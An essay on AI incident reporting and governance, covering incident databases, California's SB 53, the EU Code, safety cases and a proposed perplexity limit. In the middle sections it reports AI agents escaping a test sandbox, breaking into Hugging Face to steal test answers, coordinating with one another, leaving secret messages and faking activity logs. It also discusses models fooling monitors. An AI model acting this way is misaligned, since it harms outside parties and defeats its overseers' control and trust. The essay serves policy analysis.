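The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an incident monitor that automatically scans the world's news for articles about harm from AI, classifies them and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor can cover far more news than a small team of editors could read. But nobody checks each story against five questions before it appears, so users have to check more themselves.

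The OECD has also published a common framework for reporting incidents, which countries can adapt to their own laws. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI model. If governments adopt it, officials in Japan and Canada could compare their reports field by field. The framework is voluntary, though, and a government can keep its own definition of a reportable incident.

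The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. It had about 300 incidents in 2022 and more than 750 in 2024, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962, with 4,743 reports attached. Stanford's AI Index, which uses the database, counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The OECD's monitor lists thousands of incidents.

The incident count also rises when more people use AI, when journalists become more interested in it, and when volunteers submit more articles, so the 56% increase in a year doesn't show that AI became 56% more harmful. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and news in English. Harm inside a private company, or in the routine decisions of a welfare office, may never reach a newspaper.

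The entries also vary widely in seriousness, but each adds one to the total. One covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while another might cover a single court filing that a firm quickly corrected.

A regulator comparing two companies would also need to know how much people used their products. Suppose one company's chatbot has 20 incidents in a billion hours of conversation, and a smaller rival's has five in 10 million hours. The first company has four times as many entries, but the rival has 500 incidents per billion hours, 25 times the first company's rate. Even comparing rates would be reliable only if journalists were equally likely to notice a failure at either company. Companies seldom publish hours of use, and the database doesn't collect them.

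### One aircraft system in two records

Incident number 3 in the database covers two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS received false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Many engineers would not call MCAS AI, since it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. But accident investigators also examined the failure, so the case shows how their record differs from one that editors assemble from the news.

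| | AI Incident Database | Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Both crashes under one number, with passengers and crew as the harmed parties | 189 deaths and the loss of one aircraft |
| Cause | Press reports that disagree about the technical and human factors | Nine contributing factors, including a design that relied on one sensor, a badly calibrated sensor, and manuals that did not explain MCAS to pilots |
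| Responsible party | Boeing, as the alleged developer | No finding of blame, but recommendations to Boeing, the airline, regulators and others |

In 2020 the entry had 18 press reports. McGregor considered it an advantage that they conflicted, because a reader could see several points of view. An engineer would still learn more from the investigators, who had the flight recorders, maintenance records and design documents. She could apply one of their findings by making sure that a single faulty sensor can't control her own system.

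Under international rules, accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to decide who is to blame. A regulator looking for a responsible firm would find Boeing's name more quickly in the AI Incident Database. But an "alleged developer" in the database is only someone whom a source has connected with the system, so the regulator would need other evidence to show that Boeing had broken the law.

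### Reports that companies have to file

News reports rarely explain why a system failed, and the company usually knows more. Some governments have therefore begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents themselves. A proposed US federal law would do the same, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) |
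|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights or property | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, with thresholds set by the Commerce Department |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Two to 15 days, depending on severity | Seven days |
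| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The Secretary of Commerce, who must tell congressional leaders about the worst incidents within 48 hours |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the four kinds of incident narrowly:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
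- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a foreign government stole the weights of the most powerful model in the world, the first item would not apply until somebody was hurt. The law's whistleblower section has a broader definition that includes damage to property, but that definition only helps decide which employees the section protects.

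The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain it through a records request, but the state may pass it to legislators, the governor, other agencies or the federal government. The public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports.

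The EU's Code requires much more, including the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, any corrective action and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An engineer at the AI Office could use such a report to look for the cause of the failure, while a lawyer there could use its timeline to check whether the company acted quickly enough.

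The Code also tells companies to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. An entry in the AI Incident Database could therefore prompt a company to investigate and then file a confidential report. The AI Act has a similar reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the AI Omnibus has delayed it.

By early December 2026, California had not published a summary of the reports it had received; the first is due from January 2027. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where companies and the public submit reports, gives no count. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Reports to the EU's AI Office are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have filed one.

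Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed the rules in September, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, and found no general federal duty to disclose such incidents in the United States. Publicly traded companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if there is no leak and no loss to investors or consumers.

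### The break-in that California did not count

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested California's definition. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack.

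*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these events with the four categories, which New York and Illinois also use. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI, and that a real attack on another company probably fell outside what the test was designed to provoke. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the harm was so far from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

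They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. California's decision not to count the break-in was public by 10 August. Later that month, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings made the case for deception much stronger but did not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

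The basic problem with this rule, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report. The government wants reports partly to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies also report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or reveal a security failure.

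A broad rule could, however, overwhelm officials with minor incidents. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable in general, but a model that escapes from its developer's test and attacks another company is hardly routine. Reporting such cases would also take companies little work, because the required report is so short.

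Even a compulsory report would have left out much of what an engineer needs. Arnold and Llerena ask how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. They also ask how long the company took to detect and stop the attack, which matters more to a regulator. A company could complete California's form without answering any of these questions.

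### What aviation does with its reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States then started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licence, unless there was a crime or an accident. This gives pilots a personal reason to report their own mistakes.

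A different organisation, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Its investigators can demand evidence, decide for themselves what to examine, and publish their conclusions. They can't order a company to change anything, but the aviation regulator has to respond formally to their recommendations.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and treats the reporter's anonymity, the enforcement of reporting and the action that follows as separate choices. A government can therefore copy one part of aviation's system without the rest, and this is largely what has happened with AI:

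| What helps in aviation | What exists for AI |
|---|---|
| Confidential reports | California and the EU keep companies' reports confidential |
| Protection for people who report their own mistakes | California protects some employees from retaliation, but its law offers companies no immunity for incidents they report |
| Independent experts who can demand evidence | Researchers investigated OpenAI by invitation and within agreed limits; the AI Office can demand documents and access to models |
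| Formal responses to recommendations | No general duty to respond to an outside investigator's recommendations |

In the OpenAI investigation, the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour, which was useful to engineers, but much less about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would want to know.

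The AI Incident Database copied aviation's searchable archive, but it lacks investigators like those whose reports fill that archive. Aviation's task is also easier because airliners do roughly the same thing everywhere, whereas AI may be driving a car in one incident and drafting a court filing in the next. McGregor notes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, but the archive is only part of the reason, since better aircraft and training also contributed.

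### From incident to fix, rule or prosecution

In response to the Boeing crashes, the company changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and regulators required new training for pilots. Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft. Prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud over what it had told the regulator about MCAS, although a judge dismissed the case in 2025 at the government's request. The AI Incident Database had little to do with any of this, and opened in the same month that American regulators let the aircraft fly again.

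It is hard to find a fix, rule or prosecution that began with an entry in the database. Editors record responses such as recalls, fines and apologies, but these are usually reactions to the event itself or to news about it. *From Incidents to Insights* acknowledges that the database has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers learn from technical failures, because it depends on the media. The paper finds the records more useful for studying how companies, victims and legislators behave after something goes wrong. It also finds, discouragingly for regulators, that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability.

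The Hugging Face break-in had clearer consequences, although they came from public disclosure, not a legally required report. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents of their own. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation.

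The November recommendations from the Governor of California cite dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. They propose broader incident reporting, tested plans for shutting models down, and giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would still have to change the definition in SB 53 to clearly require companies to report another escape like the one in July.

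## Safety cases, capability thresholds and a proposed shared measure

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Developers make this argument in advance, whereas an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. Britain has required safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The EU's confidential Model Report is partly similar, because developers must explain in it why they accept the remaining risks.

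### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants to measure how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks, as OpenAI was doing when its models broke into Hugging Face. It could first write a small safety case. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | What the company writes | How a critic could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testing this model in our sandbox will not lead to an attack on anyone outside the company | The claim doesn't cover the company's own systems |
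| Argument | The sandbox stops nearly all escapes, and a monitor detects the rest in time for staff to shut the model down | A model that can escape may also be able to fool the monitor |
| Evidence | In trials, one escape attempt in 100 got past the sandbox, and the monitor missed one escape in 20 | The trials used an older, weaker model |

If the two safeguards fail independently, about one attempt in 2,000 will succeed without anyone noticing (1/100 × 1/20). The company should expect five undetected escapes in a test with 10,000 attempts, so its evidence doesn't support its claim. If every model that gets out can also fool the monitor, the number rises to 100.

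An engineer would probably start with that link between the two failures. A lawyer might care more about who approved the claim, and whether staff later changed the sandbox that the argument relied on. Both can see which step of the argument each test is meant to support, which is often hard to tell from a long system card.

This example relies on controlling a model that might be dangerous. A developer can also argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to misuse it. The last argument is the hardest to support with tests, because a model might behave well only while people are testing it.

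### A proposed trading zone

Some AI safety researchers want to use safety cases to bring together basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers. They describe the safety case as a boundary object in a trading zone, and compare it with the radio equipment in Galison's account of wartime radar. Physicists saw that equipment as an application of their theory and engineers saw a design problem, while the government saw something it needed to win the war. A safety case would also look different to each group:

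- Applied scientists would see something to build. They would design the tests and safeguards, and tell policymakers what evidence a developer can realistically supply.
- Basic researchers would see a source of questions. If nobody can say whether a sandbox and a monitor will fail together, that gap gives a theorist a useful problem to work on.
- Policymakers would see a standard they could write into law, and regulators would have to understand the argument well enough to judge whether a developer had met it.

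The researchers admit that nobody can yet make a sound safety case for highly advanced AI with correspondingly high risks. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that the chance of damage to its core is below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they understand the physics and because official guidance sets out which methods and assumptions are acceptable, but AI has no comparable theory.

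That is a serious difficulty for the comparison with radar. The physicists and engineers could switch on a set and see whether it detected an aircraft, but a safety case against a rare catastrophe might look correct for years only because the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The researchers also acknowledge that their use of Galison's idea is unusual, because they use it to plan a collaboration rather than to explain a past one.

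Still, researchers could use a safety case to organise their work before anyone can complete one, because an honest attempt would show what is missing. But if a law required a finished case before the science exists, companies would have to produce documents with the right headings but without adequate evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

This went badly wrong for Britain's Ministry of Defence. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe.

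BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft on the ministry's behalf, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team and QinetiQ approved the safety case without checking it properly.

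Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork. AI companies could easily make a similar mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster, especially when the new model can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. Anthropic did a little of this for Claude Opus 4 by having a second team criticise its Frontier Red Team's report.

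The Nimrod case shows that independent reviewers can fail as well as authors. Anyone who counted the open hazards would have known the work was incomplete, even without expertise in fuel systems. The ministry had two sets of readers who could have counted them, and neither stopped the approval.

### Promises and judgement calls

AI companies release models without waiting for a complete safety case. Most leading developers have published frameworks with capability thresholds and apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic originally organised its framework around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical.

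OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), it concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept that risk.

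An outsider may read "OpenAI will not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards" as a promise. Inside the company, someone has to decide whether the model is High and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the sentence can also be read as describing a judgment. The difference between the two readings may not become apparent until a decision would hurt the company.

This happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI (Bilge, 2026), compared the announcement with the framework's rules for Critical models. It also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether models had reached the thresholds. Being unable to rule out Critical abilities is weaker than finding that a model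 has them, so a critic can reasonably argue that the precautions should apply as soon as the danger is plausible, while the company can wait for its own advisers to conclude that the model has reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

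Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. It had also found thresholds less clear than it expected. Samadi notes that Anthropic admitted it had become harder to rule out that a model had reached some thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

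In place of the old commitment, Anthropic relied more on written arguments. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on its released models and some internal ones. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. These reports are closer to safety cases than the earlier labels were, because readers can examine the reasoning. METR, for example, criticized the February report's argument about automated research.

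Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to deal with AI risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. Other critics felt that Anthropic had benefited from a reputation for binding promises and had dropped the most important one when it became inconvenient.

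The old promise was never absolute, since an earlier version of the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor passed the same threshold first, and the company could always amend its own rules. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a serious disadvantage, which is most likely when rivals are close behind or ahead. The new condition allows Anthropic to continue if it is not in the lead.

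How much this matters depends on how other companies would have responded to a pause by Anthropic. If they would have slowed down too, or if the pause would have given governments time to act, the company gave up something valuable. If they would have carried on, the pause would have reduced Anthropic's influence more than it reduced the risk. Nobody has been able to test this, and both sides have reason to prefer a limit that applies to every company.

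### Perplexity as a common limit

By October 2026, people at AI companies, non-profits and government agencies were discussing such a limit at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) attributed some of the urgency to the Hugging Face break-in. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure how far models had advanced. Eight days later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on his idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

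The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Engineers test it on text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose there are three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these:

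(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = (1/64)^(1/3) = 1/4, so the perplexity is 4

The model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models' perplexities were about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

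*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Better prediction should therefore indicate greater general ability. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing prediction figures would help competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

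Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In effect, the shared measure would determine when a company had to stop and make a safety case. Altman and Brockman say common rules are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause even if other companies didn't.

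Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) took the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but no company can break the rule until somebody sets a number for the limit.

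Choosing the number would be difficult even if everyone wanted one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Engineers can forecast a model's loss fairly well before they train it, but they know much less about whether the model will be able to help make a weapon at 0.70 or only at 0.65.

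### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit.

It misses a large part of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Loss measures only the first stage. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

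| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Ability score (higher means more capable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noticed that loss also barely changed in OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

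Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Cheating on most tests takes some effort because they reward high performance, but a company near this limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. Kaplan thinks a company could achieve this by changing its training methods, at almost no cost and without weakening the finished model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

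He also fears that if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make AI more dangerous, although that depends on how much companies can gain from extra reinforcement learning without better pretraining.

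### Why two companies' figures don't match

Unlike the physicists and mathematicians who disagreed about n3, OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet compare their results directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two curves.

Even with the same text, perplexity depends on how a company divides the text into tokens. In the earlier example, the model gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/64 and divided it into three tokens, so its perplexity was 4. If another company's model gives the phrase the same probability but divides it into six tokens, its perplexity is 2. The second model seems much better, although both predicted the phrase equally well.

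Engineers could solve this part of the problem by measuring loss per character, and a neutral organisation could test every model on the same text, which would have to stay secret so that models could not learn it. The organisation would also need access to each model as it was after pretraining, which companies rarely give. Mowshowitz thinks the figures can be useful before any of this happens, since a regulator could compare each company's models with its earlier ones.

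Kaplan would add three other measures: an overall ability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability score would resemble the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which combines many tests into one scale. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, much as examiners can compare students who sat different exams if enough of the exams overlap.

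This measure would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's version of it. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic added many private tests to the public method, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Readers of Kaplan's comparison therefore have to trust one company's scores as evidence of a flaw in another company's measure. The pattern is still believable, because o3 was plainly better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming.

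### Whether one number can coordinate rivals

Governments like a single number because it is simple to put into a rule, and they have mostly used computing power. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that governments' laws assumed more capable AI would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Perplexity would at least register improvements in pretraining that need no extra computing power.

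Perplexity has already led rivals to exchange information they used to keep secret. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures, and it did so four days later. Kaplan then used OpenAI's data to find a specific fault in OpenAI's proposal. For a few days the two companies acted rather like partners in a trading zone, though governance professionals mostly had to watch. Altman linked the discussion to an accord with the White House in which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards, so officials may have a way to join in.

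However, loss works as a limit in only one direction. Kaplan's figures suggest that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak. Officials could therefore demand a safety case and an outside inspection when the loss is low, but they shouldn't waive either just because it is high.

Using several measures would close some of these gaps, but it would bring back the judgement calls that a single number was supposed to avoid. Somebody would have to decide what to do about a model with a modest ability score that was unusually good at evading monitors. For now, the companies make such decisions themselves. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after one of its agents got out of a sandbox. In November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. No common limit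 required either pause or set its length.

Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside AI companies to verify the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. These evaluators could look at the training methods as well as the final loss, so they might notice if a company had deliberately made its model predict text badly, which a regulator could not tell from the final loss alone.

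## People who interpret the documents: aircraft repair, the US census and AI testing bodies

Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who will need to understand its training methods well enough to notice a manipulated loss figure and explain to a regulator why it matters. A better form can't give them that ability. Two cases from outside AI show how much depends on people who have it. In one, engineers approve unusual aircraft repairs, and in the other, the US Census Bureau tried to explain a new privacy method to everyone who uses its figures.

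### What the repair records left out

Airlines follow the manufacturer's manuals for most repairs. When the manuals don't cover the damage, the airline asks the manufacturer whether a proposed repair is safe. In *Achieving Safety* (2002), Lutters and Ackerman studied an American office that answers these questions. Lutters spent 13 months there and followed 20 requests through the organisation. The study uses invented names for the airlines and engineers.

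Two groups did most of the work on damaged airframes. The 27 engineers in the Structures group dealt with the airlines, and their pay depended partly on how quickly they answered. The 32 engineers in the Stress group calculated whether a repair would be strong enough. They had no contact with the airlines, so that they would not be tempted to please a customer.

Both groups used a database of past requests. Each record summarised the airline's question, the stress analysis, the answer, and any approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Lutters and Ackerman treat these records as boundary objects.

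One request concerned a 30-year-old airliner. A plate that helps attach the tail to the body had 11 fasteners, but the blueprint showed 13. The FAA had ordered airlines to inspect this part, and the airline wanted to know whether it could fit a new plate with 11.

Nadya, a Structures engineer, couldn't tell from the airline's sketches where the two missing fasteners should have been. She phoned and learned that the 11 fasteners were evenly spaced. She guessed that somebody in the factory had drilled the holes wrongly and a supervisor had approved it, but she had no hope of finding the paperwork. In the database she found a 1982 case that "sounded identical", but it had too little detail to rely on and was older than the FAA's order.

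Samir, in the Stress group, then decided not to do the usual calculations. The plate had held for 30 years, so he concluded that 11 fasteners were enough, and his supervisor and a senior engineer agreed. Lutters and Ackerman believe he was also relying on the airline's reputation, since its mechanics would probably have found and reported any trouble.

Samir's judgement was about one aircraft and the people who looked after it, but an engineer who found this record years later could easily take it as proof that 11 fasteners are always enough. He trusted a foreign airline much less when it found a large crack in the same part. The airline wanted to keep flying for 1,000 hours while it waited for a replacement, and Samir had no power to ground a foreign aircraft. He designed a temporary repair that would last six months, but expected the airline to put off ordering the part until the six months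 were over.

Samir's argument about the fasteners resembles the assumption that Haddon-Cave blamed for the Nimrod disaster, that an aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years. This reasoning is more convincing for one plate that competent mechanics have inspected repeatedly than for a whole aircraft, but it depends on knowing the mechanics. Lutters and Ackerman described how the engineers reached their decisions but did not test whether the decisions were right.

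The records could also mislead readers about how the office had reached a decision. In another case, a Stress engineer, Kai, needed advice from a different department about a replacement door. To save time, he walked over and asked instead of formally reassigning the request. His supervisor then edited the record to look as though Kai had followed the official procedure. Kai also wanted a colleague to talk the airline's crew through the door's measurements, but he did not make this a written requirement because that might have implied that the crew was incompetent.

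Lutters and Ackerman suggest adding short notes on what was happening at an airline when an engineer wrote a record. They doubt anyone would write much more, because the records could become evidence in a legal dispute. Lawyers at AI companies have the same reason to keep candid opinions out of a system card.

When a repair needed an FAA certificate, a senior engineer whom the FAA had selected and trained made the final check. This engineer worked for the manufacturer but also reported to the FAA. Lutters and Ackerman defend this arrangement because they think only an insider can tell a sensible shortcut from a dangerous one, and because the public could request a federal employee's files, which might contain trade secrets.

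After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees who did similar work for the FAA had conflicts of interest, and that some had failed to pass on important information. A checker who knows a company well can understand its documents better, but may find it harder to contradict the company.

### The Census Bureau's new privacy method

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed figures about the population without revealing anyone's answers. These duties conflict in small places, because if a table shows one 90-year-old on a street, the neighbours know whose details they are reading.

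The Census Bureau used to protect people's privacy by withholding some tables and swapping some records. It kept the details secret because an attacker who knew them might be able to undo the changes. The Bureau later tested this protection by attacking its own 2010 tables, and correctly reconstructed the data of as much as 17% of the US population, according to *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020).

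In 2017 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. The method adds random noise to the figures and puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person. Imagine running the process on two versions of the census that differ only in whether they include you. For every possible published result:

probability of the result with you ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without you

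The same limit applies the other way round. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, your presence in the data can make a result at most about 10% more likely, but if ε is 1, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely.

A simple way to protect a single head count is to add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. That is about 1.4 people when ε is 1, and 14 people when ε is 0.1. Neither would matter in a city of a million, but 14 people is nearly half of a block of 30. When 100 such blocks are added up, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is about 140 people in 3,000, or 5%. The Bureau's actual method was more complicated because it had to spread the protection over many tables.

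The Bureau had used differential privacy since 2008 in OnTheMap, an online map of where Americans live and work. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018) reports that this experience helped surprisingly little with a national census, for which no ready-made version of the method existed.

### What each group needed from the Bureau

The noise that the Census Bureau adds to its data protects people even if everyone knows how it works, so the Bureau could publish its method for the first time, and it published a great deal. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) uses public documents to study how different groups responded.

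| Group | What they needed | What the Bureau offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | A way to check the method and estimate its errors | Source code and the value of ε | The noisy figures before further corrections |
| Demographers and other social scientists | A comparison with figures they knew | Six sets of demonstration data, made by applying versions of the new method to the 2010 census | Details of the old method |
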